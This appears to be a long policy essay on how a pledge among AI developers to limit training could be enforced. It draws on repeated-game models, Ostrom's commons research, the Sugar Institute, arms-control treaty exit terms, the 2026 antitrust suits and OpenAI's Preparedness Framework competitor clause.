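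*Generous tit for tat* avoids long feuds by ignoring some defections. There is a limit to how many it can ignore. A company that breaks the pledge once gains 2 in that round, and loses 3 in the next if it returns to restraint while its rival retaliates. If the rival forgives a proportion g of breaches, a single breach does not pay as long as

3(1 − g) ≥ 2

The rival can therefore forgive up to a third of breaches, provided that both companies are very patient.

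People seem to do well with a similar approach. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber had volunteers play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which a computer reversed as many as one move in eight. When the payoffs made cooperation sustainable, the successful strategies did not retaliate after a first defection, and many went back to cooperating after punishing.

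The volunteers played in pairs for small sums, and no single defection could win the whole game. By contrast, a developer that waits for a second breach may already be too far behind its rival. Retaliation is also harder to interpret in a group. If A exceeds the cap to punish D, B and C see two companies over the limit and may think that A has defected too. A formal finding against D, with a stated ceiling on the response, would let them tell A's retaliation from a defection.

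### Ostrom's work on shared resources

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage shared irrigation systems, fishing grounds and forests. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she concluded that long-lasting arrangements tended to have graduated sanctions. The penalty for a first offence was often small, with larger penalties for serious or repeated offences.

Her later chapter in *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, 2009) helps explain why a small penalty can be enough. Some groups of users make their own rules, monitor one another and punish offenders at their own expense. They also follow burdensome rules as long as they believe most others do. This condition resembles a staying threshold. A small penalty can preserve that belief by showing everyone that somebody is checking, without driving the offender out.

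Ostrom's research also supports starting with a private query. In laboratory experiments, people overused a shared resource when they decided anonymously and could not communicate, but not when they could talk face to face. Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, pointed out that this contradicts game theory, which predicts that talk without enforcement makes no difference.

Her evidence on sanctions comes mostly from case studies, so it is hard to tell whether graduated sanctions made these groups last or whether groups with more trust could be lenient. A developer's breach could also be large and impossible to undo, whereas a farmer who takes water out of turn does limited damage and will see his neighbours again next week.

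Outsiders are another difficulty. Ostrom's chapter describes research by Edella Schlager, who found that inshore fishers were better able to regulate and invest in their fishery if they had the right to exclude others. The signatories of an AI pledge have no right to stop an outsider from training a model.

### Limited retaliation in the Sugar Institute

The Sugar Institute is a closer commercial parallel. Fourteen companies with nearly all of America's cane sugar refining capacity formed it in December 1927, and it operated until the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1936. Genesove and Mullin (2001), in *Rules, Communication and Collusion*, studied more than 500 pages of meeting notes that an executive at one of the refiners wrote between January 1929 and mid-1930.

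The refiners agreed on detailed rules of trade that made secret discounts easier to detect, but they did not directly fix prices or market shares. Their margins rose by 20 to 25 cents per hundred pounds compared with the previous three years.

Some refiners cheated anyway. The others typically let occasional incidents pass. They responded to open violations, or to a consistent pattern of cheating, with violations of the same kind and degree, and reserved harsh retaliation for massive cheating. Green and Porter's theory of price wars would not have predicted these graduated responses.

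Weekly meetings made this leniency easier. Members announced unusual plans in advance so that rivals would not mistake them for cheating, and when a company was suspected, the group discussed whether it was at fault. The rules also covered likely excuses. A refiner could give a favoured customer a discount by pretending that the sugar was water-damaged, so members had to report the amount, location, price and reason for every sale of damaged sugar. An AI pledge that exempts safety research from a training cap would have a similar loophole, and could require the same kind of report on every exempt training run.

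The refiners held back partly because their contracts with selling agents limited how they could retaliate. They could also match an announced price cut within minutes, so only secret discounts could take customers from rivals. A developer might need months to match a rival's training run, which makes it riskier to let a breach pass.

Genesove and Mullin's *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange* notes that a trade association has less power to inspect its members than a head office has to inspect its divisions. This is another reason for the signatories of an AI pledge to grant auditors access when they join.

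### Whether mild first steps invite small breaches

If a first breach leads only to a private query, every signatory may decide to commit one. Six companies could each exceed the cap by 5 per cent, apologise and keep the benefit. This is a serious objection to graduated responses whose early steps carry no penalty.

A mild response can remove the gain from a breach. Suppose a company exceeds its computing allowance by 5 units, and auditors catch 80 per cent of breaches. To cancel the average gain, the pledge has to deduct at least 5/0.8 = 6.25 units from the company's later allowance. Kyoto's rule of deducting the excess plus 30 per cent would take 6.5 units. That is just enough, but only if the pledge fixes later allowances in advance, which Kyoto did not do. The deduction should be larger if computing power is worth more now than next quarter, which is likely in a race.

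A harsh penalty may not prevent small breaches. If reporting a 5 per cent excess could end the pledge, the other companies would have good reason to keep quiet about it. They are more likely to report it if the consequence is a deduction. The panel can also keep a record of its findings, so that a company's earlier breaches still count in later quarters.

Repayment works badly against a single breach large enough to give a company a permanent lead, because a smaller allowance next quarter hardly matters by then. For such a breach, the pledge has to rely on early detection and on the threat of immediately releasing the other signatories from their commitments, which is a limited deterrent when one developer could win outright.

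### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, published an early proposal for joint action in September 2023. Under their scheme, called *coordinated pausing*, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work, and the other developers pause related work when they learn of the result. They all analyse the danger, add safeguards and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

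"Coordinated Pausing" (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes four versions of a scheme for AI developers to pause their work. In the first, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the second, developers collectively agree to pause under certain conditions and hold each other to account. In the third, one auditor tests all the participants' models, and in the fourth, the law requires testing and pausing.

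One company's breach of a reciprocal pledge can free the others from restraint, whereas under coordinated pausing, one company's failed test requires the others to show more restraint. A false finding under coordinated pausing would therefore cause an unnecessary pause rather than release the others from their commitments. With six developers and the same 2 per cent error rate, all six would pause unnecessarily about once every nine quarters. These pauses would be expensive, but the agreement would survive them. The scheme would still need a response to a developer that refused to pause, and a ladder of graduated responses could provide one.

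No group of developers has adopted the version based on mutual accountability, and the pauses of 2026 were separate decisions. The closest later proposal is the second step of Amodei's plan. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes how it might work through capability checkpoints. For example, a model that could exploit software flaws at a certain rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer continued.

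### The antitrust suit of September 2026

Alaga and Schuett had warned that their scheme might violate antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs claim that the companies largely reached their agreement to slow down on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's proposals. The plaintiffs say that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. Their complaint is that the companies agreed to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to a company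 slowing down by itself, as the Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* reported.

SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI split off. As of early December, no ruling had been reported on whether the companies had made an agreement or whether it was illegal.

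Another lawsuit could have the opposite effect. In November, four non-profit groups asked a state court in San Francisco to stop five developers from building or releasing new models, according to *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* in Tom's Guide.

### Why joint retaliation adds to the legal risk

American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal regardless of their effects. They judge others by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warned that a court could see a pacing agreement as a limit on output.

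A safety motive may not protect an agreement from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers, rejecting its argument that low bids would lead to dangerous structures.

A ladder of responses could make the case against a pledge stronger. Written penalties would help plaintiffs prove that the companies had made a real agreement instead of merely praising one another's essays. Some of the penalties could also raise claims of their own:

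- To detect a breach, companies may have to exchange plans for training and release, which are commercially sensitive.
- If they jointly deny a rival access to shared tools or research, it may accuse them of a boycott.
- If they agree how much extra training each may do in response to a breach, they are again setting output together.

Release itself is less of a problem because it lets the companies compete again. But the threat of release helps enforce the original limit, so a court would probably consider the two together.

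The signatories could reduce the legal risk by letting auditors see sensitive plans and pass on only their conclusions, and by having each company decide for itself whether to use a right to relax its commitments or leave the pledge. These precautions would not make an unlawful cap lawful.

### The dispute over a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei asked the American government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, though Altman saw no need to wait for one. That waiver might let companies discuss a suspected breach, but it would not obviously let them punish the breach together. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown.

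Officials were mostly unsympathetic to an AI antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Some senators tried to add an exemption to a defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Senator Josh Hawley rejected the idea outright at a hearing on 30 September (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*).

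The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed a panel of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but saw value in official guidance. Several suggested a *business review letter*, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. One expert doubted that agencies could lawfully weigh safety against lost competition. The responses are anonymous, and the panel is not a representative sample.

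Guidance would reassure companies about legal action by the agency that issued it, but customers and state governments could still sue. An agency can also change its position. The Sugar Institute had the Justice Department vet its first code of ethics, but the department later prosecuted the refiners.

An American antitrust waiver would not protect the companies in Europe. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and its only informal safe harbour since then for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. A law that set both the limit and the penalties would avoid much of this difficulty, because developers would be obeying the government instead of enforcing an agreement against one another.

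## Notice and grace periods

Each step in a series of graduated responses takes time, and at least one company has to hold back while it passes. A pledge can run three separate clocks:

- a *notice period* runs from a company's announcement that it will withdraw until the withdrawal takes effect, and the company must comply throughout;
- a *cure period* gives a company in breach time to return to compliance, while the others stay bound;
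- a *standstill* keeps the remaining signatories bound for a while after another company has gone for good.

Cure periods and standstills are both grace periods. A notice period puts the remaining signatories at little disadvantage if the departing company keeps to the pledge during it, because nobody is racing yet. During a standstill, the departing company can race while its rivals wait.

### What each period is for

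A notice period gives the other signatories time to persuade the departing one to stay. North Korea announced on 12 March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. After talks with the United States, it suspended the withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal again and claimed that only one day of notice remained because the rest had passed in 1993. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* lets a state revoke its notice before it takes effect, but has no rule for pausing the notice and resuming it later. A pledge could avoid this dispute by requiring a company that suspends its notice to restart the full period if it later decides to leave.

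An AI company's own staff, some of whom petitioned for a slower pace in 2026, might try to persuade it to stay in the pledge. A notice period would give them a known deadline. But persuasion often fails. The five countries that left the Mine Ban Convention each had to give six months' notice, and none reversed its decision.

A cure period lets an honest company correct a mistake, such as miscounting its computing power, but the company should have to stop any excess computing at once. Otherwise, a company with 20 days left in a forbidden training run could finish it within a 30-day cure period. Deleting the model afterwards would not erase what the company had learnt. In *Part III* of their study of AI chips that can prove how their owners have used them, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that a state caught in a breach could rebuild trust by temporarily accepting more intrusive inspections.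 A developer could do the same.

Companies that wait out a cure period also need protection. Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention, a state that knows about a breach but acts as if it accepts that the treaty remains in force can lose the right to object. A company that waited might face the same argument, so the pledge should state that waiting does not waive any right.

A standstill gives the remaining signatories time to find out who is staying, and gives a second audit team time to check a report of open defection. When a withdrawal is announced, they can do this work during the notice period, so a standstill is useful only when an exit comes without notice, as with an open defection or a takeover that closes within days of becoming public.

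The end of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited American and Russian missile defences, shows how governments can use a notice period. The United States gave notice on 13 December 2001 and left on 13 June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. About three weeks before it left, the two countries signed a new treaty to reduce their nuclear warheads. The American exit led Russia to declare the next day that it was no longer bound by START II, an older warhead treaty that had never taken effect, but the two governments had already agreed on its replacement.

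### The cost of a late response

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the grim strategy punishes a defector in the next round. If the others respond only after m rounds, the defector enjoys the payoff from racing alone, T, for m rounds before everyone races:

breaking the pledge = T + δT + … + δᵐ⁻¹T + δᵐP/(1 − δ)

Keeping the pledge is still worth R/(1 − δ), so restraint holds if

δᵐ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

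With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. The threat therefore works only on a company that values a payoff m rounds away at least half as much as the same payoff today.

In the last column of the table, the defector also has a 10 per cent chance of getting permanently ahead in each round it races alone, so the condition becomes (0.9δ)ᵐ ≥ 0.5.

| Rounds before the others respond | Lowest δ that sustains restraint | Lowest δ with a 10 per cent chance per round of a permanent lead |
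|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 0.91 | none |

If the others take seven rounds to respond, the defector will more likely than not have already won, and no amount of patience makes restraint worthwhile.

The delay m starts when the defector stops complying and ends when its rivals are racing too. Suppose the auditors take three weeks to discover a breach, the panel takes two weeks to rule on it, the standstill lasts two weeks, and the rivals then need six weeks to start a training run. The delay is then 13 weeks. If the pledge lets the rivals start preparing as soon as the auditors discover the breach, their six weeks overlap with the ruling and the standstill, and the delay falls to nine weeks. In that case the standstill adds nothing to the delay, because the rivals would need the full six weeks even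 without it.

Having no standstill is also dangerous, because signatories can respond to a reported violation before auditors have checked it. If B hears on Monday that A has started a forbidden run, B may start its own on Tuesday, and the auditors may clear A on Wednesday. B could stop its run, but C might already have responded to it.

### Quick responses and hardware-enabled agreements

Aarne and Petrie looked at the speed of response in agreements between states. They considered two types of agreement that AI chips with a built-in security processor could support. In a verification-based agreement, the chips prove what their owners have done but do not prevent violations. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden computations, and all or most parties must approve any change to the rules.

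Aarne and Petrie argue that verification would probably be steadier than a ruleset, because each side can drop its own restraint as soon as it detects the other's defection. Nobody can abandon a ruleset overnight, so a state that secretly found a way around the restrictions could build a lead while its rival was still trying to unlock its own chips.

Their model has two blocs and gives continued cooperation a value of 1. Let W be the value of winning a race, p the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and v the chance that the first to defect would win if there is no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Neither side gains by defecting if

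W × (1 − p) × v < 1

If W is 1.5 and p is 0.1, the agreement is stable as long as v, the defector's chance of winning, is below about 0.74. An immediate response keeps v close to 0.5, and a delay raises it. If each week without a response added two percentage points to v (an invented figure), the agreement could survive a delay of about 12 weeks. If W were 2, it could survive less than three. A W of 1.5 may suit a state that mainly wants to keep what it has, but a company hoping to dominate a new market might value winning more.

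Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that quick responses also have a drawback. When a verification-based agreement breaks down, both sides can immediately use their large numbers of unrestricted chips for forbidden training. A state openly leaving a ruleset, by contrast, would first have to manufacture unrestricted chips, which would give the others time to react. Verification would also fail if a few hours of cheating could give a state a decisive advantage, though Aarne and Petrie thought this implausible in April 2025.

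A pledge among developers would resemble the verification-based agreement, since nothing in their chips would stop them from breaking it. But in the model, every detected defection is real, so it supports a quick response to a confirmed breach, not a response to a suspicion. The model also treats losing to a rival as equal to catastrophe, and the paper acknowledges that a more realistic assumption could make defection more tempting.

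### Treaty periods and AI timescales

Governments have usually set notice and grace periods of months or years. The periods in the table come from the treaty texts, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as reproduced in *Text of the Treaty* by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, and the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* (2015). The last column divides each period by seven weeks, which was about the median time a model spent at the top before another overtook it, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

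| Agreement | Notice | Main conditions | Number of seven-week spells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | "Extraordinary events" must have jeopardised the country's supreme interests, and it must explain them to the other parties and the UN Security Council | 2 |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | 6 months | Extraordinary events must have jeopardised supreme interests | 4 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | 6 months | Same as the ABM Treaty | 4 |
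| Mine Ban Convention (1997) | 6 months | If the country is then at war, it stays bound until the war ends | 4 |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 1 year | No notice in a party's first three years | 7 |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 1 year | No notice in a party's first three years | 7 |
| Vienna Convention, Article 56 | At least 1 year | Applies when a treaty has no exit terms but allows withdrawal by implication | 7 |
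| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | Could not end before 31 December 1936 | 15 |

The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, is the closest of these to a reciprocal pledge with automatic release. If one country gave two years' notice, the treaty would end for all five, and they had to meet within a year of the notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the five met in London a year later, but Japan walked out in January 1936 and the treaty ended that December.

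AI developers measure their leads in weeks or months. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling his company's six-week delay "very substantial". According to WPXI, he also said American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that had to give a year's notice could lose that entire lead before it was free to respond to a developer outside the pledge. It would probably refuse to sign, or openly break the pledge when it needed to respond.

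Treaty procedures for dealing with a breach are slower still. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that wants to suspend a treaty because of a breach must normally give the others at least three months to object. If one objects, the two sides have a year to settle the matter. If they fail, either can ask for a conciliation commission, which can take four months to appoint and another year to report. With an objection on the last day of a three-month notice period, the process can take about 31 months, and the commission's report is not binding.

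Notice of two or three months, a cure period of up to a month and a standstill of about two weeks would suit AI developers better. These lengths are only a guess based on how fast the industry moves, since developers haven't tried any of them in a pledge.

### How a notice period can start a rush

Suppose a pledge with six signatories requires 90 days' notice, and signatory A gives notice on 1 March. A will be free on 30 May. If signatory B waits until 1 May to give notice, it will be bound until 30 July, two months longer than A. B can avoid this by giving notice on the same day as A, and it has little to lose by doing so if it can later revoke the notice without penalty. The other four can reason the same way, so all six might give notice within a week although only A wants to leave. Each announcement would then make the others expect more exits, as in a bank run.

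A common exit date would remove the need to hurry. Any company that gave notice before A left could leave on the same day as A, so B could wait until late May to give notice. But then all five might wait until the last day and act on guesses about one another.

To prevent that, each company could privately tell the panel its staying threshold. The panel would work out the largest group that could stay together and announce the result. In the earlier example in which C needs three others, B would leave with A, and C, D, E and F would stay. A false belief about D could no longer cause C to leave. The companies would have little reason to lie, because a company that reported too high a number could end up outside a group it wanted to stay in, and one that reported too low a number could end up in a group too small for it. The method would work less well if a company cared which rivals stayed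 as well as how many.

Companies may also prepare to race while they are still complying. Governments have done this openly. Britain began building two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the naval limits expired. The United States started building a missile defence site in Alaska two days after it left the ABM Treaty, and tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days after the INF Treaty ended. An AI developer could reserve chips, collect data and hire staff without exceeding a training cap.

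Rivals that prepare to train during a notice period can respond to an exit at once, which strengthens the threat of retaliation. But these preparations also make the pledge harder to save, since a company that has paid for a large training run will be reluctant to cancel it. The Vienna Convention requires states that have suspended a treaty to avoid acts that would obstruct its resumption. A pledge could similarly let companies reserve chips during a notice period, but forbid contracts they could not cancel and require them to report their preparations to the auditors.

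A notice period can also become meaningless if signatories suspend their participation before it ends. The INF Treaty formally remained in force for six months after the United States gave notice on 2 February 2019, but the United States and Russia both suspended their participation the same day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. A pledge could prevent this by allowing suspension only after the panel has confirmed a breach.

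### Obligations of a departing company

If a company leaves partway through a year, the pledge should reduce any yearly allowance in proportion. Otherwise, a company allowed 400 units of computing power a year could use all 400 by the end of March and then leave. With a proportional allowance, it could use only 100.

The pledge could also stop a company from leaving while auditors are investigating it, by starting the notice period only when the investigation ends. North Korea gave notice of its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, only weeks after nuclear inspectors had demanded access to two suspicious sites. Rivals might use this rule to keep a company that had done nothing wrong from leaving, so only the auditors should be able to open an investigation, and it should have to end within a fixed time, perhaps 60 days.

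Ukraine's wartime attempt to suspend the Mine Ban Convention suggests that even a well-designed bar on withdrawal may fail when a party feels it has no choice.

Finally, leaving should not cancel responsibility for earlier breaches. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, a state that withdraws from a treaty has no further obligations under it but keeps those it has already incurred, unless the treaty provides otherwise. A pledge should state this explicitly, to prevent an exit like Canada's from Kyoto. The auditors would need access to a former signatory's records from its time as a member, and signatories would have to agree to this when they joined.

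Collecting a penalty from a company that has left would be difficult, particularly if the pledge is not an enforceable contract. Each signatory could instead pay a deposit to an independent trustee when it joins, and lose it if the auditors later find a serious breach. The deposit may not be much of a deterrent, though. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, WPXI reported, so losing $1 billion would be a small price for a lasting lead.

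## Partial-release clauses

Once a company has left a simple reciprocal pledge for good, the others must either keep all their promises or drop them all. A *partial-release clause* loosens some obligations after an exit and leaves the rest in force. The naval powers tried both approaches between the world wars. Under the Washington treaty of 1922, Japan's notice in December 1934 ended the limits for all five members two years later. The treaties signed in London in 1930 and 1936 had *escalator clauses*, which let members build more or bigger ships if an outsider did, without ending the treaty.

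### Four ways to loosen a pledge

A pledge can release its members from only the obligations it names, as Article 25 of the 1936 treaty did. According to the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, the article applied when a country outside the treaty authorised, built or bought a ship that exceeded the limits. A member that wanted to respond had to tell the others exactly what it planned and why, and the members then tried to agree on the smallest possible departures from the limits. Three months after the first notice, each member could exceed the limits on the size and guns of ships unless they had agreed otherwise. Members still had to send one another the details of every new ship before construction began, and could not pass warships to foreign navies.

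An AI pledge could similarly loosen a training cap after an exit but keep the duty to report accidents. A company that expected to want more freedom could abuse this design during drafting by getting its least convenient promises onto the list of those that an exit would loosen. The naval treaty also let each member judge what its own security required, so a member could have used one oversized foreign ship as an excuse for a much larger response.

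A second design makes the release proportional to the departure. In 1930 the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan agreed on total tonnages for several types of warship. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* gives the escalator clause, Article 21, which allowed any of the three to increase its tonnage by a stated amount if new construction by any other country threatened it. The other two could then make "a proportionate increase" in the same type of ship. The Americans and the British could each have 150,000 tons of destroyers and Japan 105,500. If Britain had added 15,000 tons of destroyers in response to French construction, the United States could presumably have added 15,000 and Japan 10,550, while the limits on cruisers and submarines stayed the same. But Britain's increase did not have to be proportional to France's, so a government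 that exaggerated the threat could have raised the limit for all three.

An AI pledge could avoid that problem by linking the new limit to what the departing company actually does:

new limit = old limit + s × (leaver's computing power − old limit)

Here s is the share of the leaver's excess that the others may match. Suppose the limit is 100 units of computing power a quarter, and company A leaves and uses 160. If s is 0.5, the limit rises to 130. If A insists on staying 60 units ahead, it moves to 190 and the limit rises to 145. Further rounds bring the limit closer to 160 but never past it. If s is 1, the limit keeps rising by 60 units every round. Full matching can therefore turn the pledge into a schedule for escalation, though it may seem fairer. Either version gives signatories that want more freedom a reason to overestimate A's use.

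Once an exit is confirmed, signatories can also release themselves from their obligations to the leaver alone, by ending its access to shared research or testing tools, while keeping all their promises to one another. The 1936 treaty had a similar effect, because members exchanged construction plans only among themselves. This design cannot loosen a training cap, because a company cannot exceed the cap to compete with the leaver and still observe it towards the other signatories. Signatories could also abuse the design by using an exit as an excuse to stop warning the leaver about dangerous faults.

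Finally, a release can be temporary. Article 24 of the 1936 treaty let a member at war suspend any of its obligations if it named them. After consulting, the others could then suspend theirs too. When the fighting stopped, the members were to agree on a date for the suspended obligations to resume. Article 26 covered other changes in circumstances. It let a member depart from the annual construction plan it had sent the others, but only for the current year and within the limits on size.

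A company could abuse a temporary release by renewing it indefinitely, or by waiting for the pledge to expire. The naval treaty expired at the end of 1942, while the Second World War was still being fought, so limits that members had suspended for the war never came back. An AI pledge would do better to restore the original limit automatically on a fixed date, so that companies wanting more time would have to justify it.

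### The battleship limit of 1938

The 1936 treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, but the gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any of the Washington powers failed to accept the lower limit by 1 April 1937. Japan did not accept it, so the higher limit applied without further negotiation. Britain had already started new battleships with 14-inch guns, while the United States started later and chose 16-inch guns. A fallback set in advance takes effect quickly, but it can put a member that complies early at a disadvantage.

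Early in 1938 Japan refused to say whether it was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons. Navy General Board, a naval history site, notes that governments lacked the solid evidence they needed to accuse another country of breaking a treaty, and describes the escalator clause as a hedge for the democracies. The clause did not require an accusation, because Japan was no longer bound by the limits.

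After three months of talks, Britain, France and the United States raised the battleship limit to 45,000 tons on 30 June 1938, an increase of 29 per cent. They kept the 16-inch limit on guns. Duff Cooper, the British navy minister, told Parliament that Britain had wanted a lower limit but that this was the lowest on which the three could agree (Hansard, 1938). Britain promised to build nothing over 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped that other European navies would do the same. Britain had separate naval treaties with Germany and the Soviet Union, so it signed a similar agreement with Germany that day and was waiting for a Soviet reply.

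The clause preserved some restraint. The three governments agreed on one new limit instead of each choosing its own, and they kept exchanging construction plans. But the limit did little to constrain the United States, whose next battleships, the Iowa class, displaced 45,000 tons, and nothing to restrain Japan, which was secretly building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons. War broke out in Europe 14 months after the agreement. In 1940, when the treaty had lost most of its force, the United States authorised battleships of about 60,000 tons. The limit may therefore have kept American designs smaller, although the war had also changed what the navy needed.

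The clause mostly made the end of the limits orderly, but it did prevent Japan's departure from immediately starting a new competition among the remaining countries. A similar clause could help AI developers B and C if each feared only A and did not want to race the other.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

The nearest thing to an escalator clause at an AI company is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that sets the company's safeguards against severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and "Critical" capability if it creates a new kind of threat. The policy covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

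The clause applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" it. OpenAI may then lower its own safeguards in the same area, but only if it:

- judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

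The summary in OpenAI's announcement mentioned only a rival's release of a high-risk system, but the policy also covers development, which would be much harder for OpenAI to confirm. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause had drawn criticism.

OpenAI decides whether it has met all these conditions. Its Safety Advisory Group, appointed by the company's leadership, makes a recommendation. The chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, and can do so without the group. A board committee oversees the process and the board can reverse the decision, but the clause does not require any outside body to agree.

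OpenAI's clause is a fairly careful partial release in one respect, since a rival's weak defences against cyberattacks would not let OpenAI relax its safeguards against biological weapons. But it has no time limit, and it doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival improves. Staying more careful than the least careful developer may also provide very little protection. If five companies had similar clauses and a sixth dropped nearly all its safeguards, each of the five could drop most of its own. Each might find that its change added only 1 per cent to the overall risk, although together the changes added about 5 per cent.

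OpenAI's reasoning applies better to misuse than to accidents. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model to plan an attack, OpenAI may prevent few attacks by refusing to help them. But a rival's badly controlled agents do not make OpenAI's agents safer. If relaxed controls gave each company's agents an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a year, a second company relaxing its controls would raise the combined chance from 1 per cent to almost 2 per cent.

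Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When the advisory group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, it has to consider the existing risk from other companies' models. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it may redact or summarise it. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the policy does not specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide, and so "isn't much of a commitment". Without a stated level, outsiders would struggle to tell whether OpenAI had begun to accept less assurance.

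The clause still appeared to be in force in early November 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But when OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September, its *Path to Astra* linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* shows the same rating levels in use on 5 November, and OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new policy among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. A clause in OpenAI's own policy cannot release it from Californian and European legal requirements, and OpenAI (2026) published another framework in May to explain how it meets them.

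Other developers have been less specific. Google DeepMind stated in its February 2025 framework that some safeguards have much less social value unless every relevant developer adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did, but it did not set conditions like OpenAI's. In its framework of the same month, Meta considered whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a rival's release of an equally dangerous model could lower the risk Meta assigned to its own. Anthropic's 2026 policy takes the opposite approach, with a promise to delay that applies mainly when the company has a significant lead.

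### Which obligations depend on rivals

OpenAI's clause loosens safeguards, but a company's safeguards often remain useful when a rival has none. A limit on pace or capability loses more of its value, because the rival may build the dangerous system anyway. The table sorts the main kinds of promise by how useful they remain when a rival doesn't keep them.

| Obligation | What it still achieves after a rival leaves | Main cost of keeping it | Treatment after an exit |
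|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training | Little, if one uncontrolled system is enough for a disaster | Falling behind the leaver | Loosen within a ceiling |
| Limit on capability | Little, once the leaver has passed it | Weaker products and research | Loosen within a ceiling |
| Delay before release | More time to find faults in the company's own model | Lost customers | Shorten, but keep a minimum |
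| Security of model weights | Keeps the company's own model from thieves | Slower research and expensive security | Keep |
| Monitoring of AI agents | Helps prevent the company's own accidents | Computing power | Keep a minimum level |
| Incident reporting | Warns other developers and the public | Embarrassment and legal exposure | Keep |
| Outside evaluators | Check the company's own models and practices | Staff time and risk to trade secrets | Keep |

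A thief would need a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, to run a stolen copy. Protecting them depends on rivals more than the table suggests, because a thief who fails at one company may steal a similar model from another. Security can also protect the pledge itself. In the discussion under Davidmanheim's post on OpenAI's proposed limits, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that developers would keep discovering better training methods while their models stayed within a capability limit. If China stole those methods, he thought, the slowdown would probably end suddenly.

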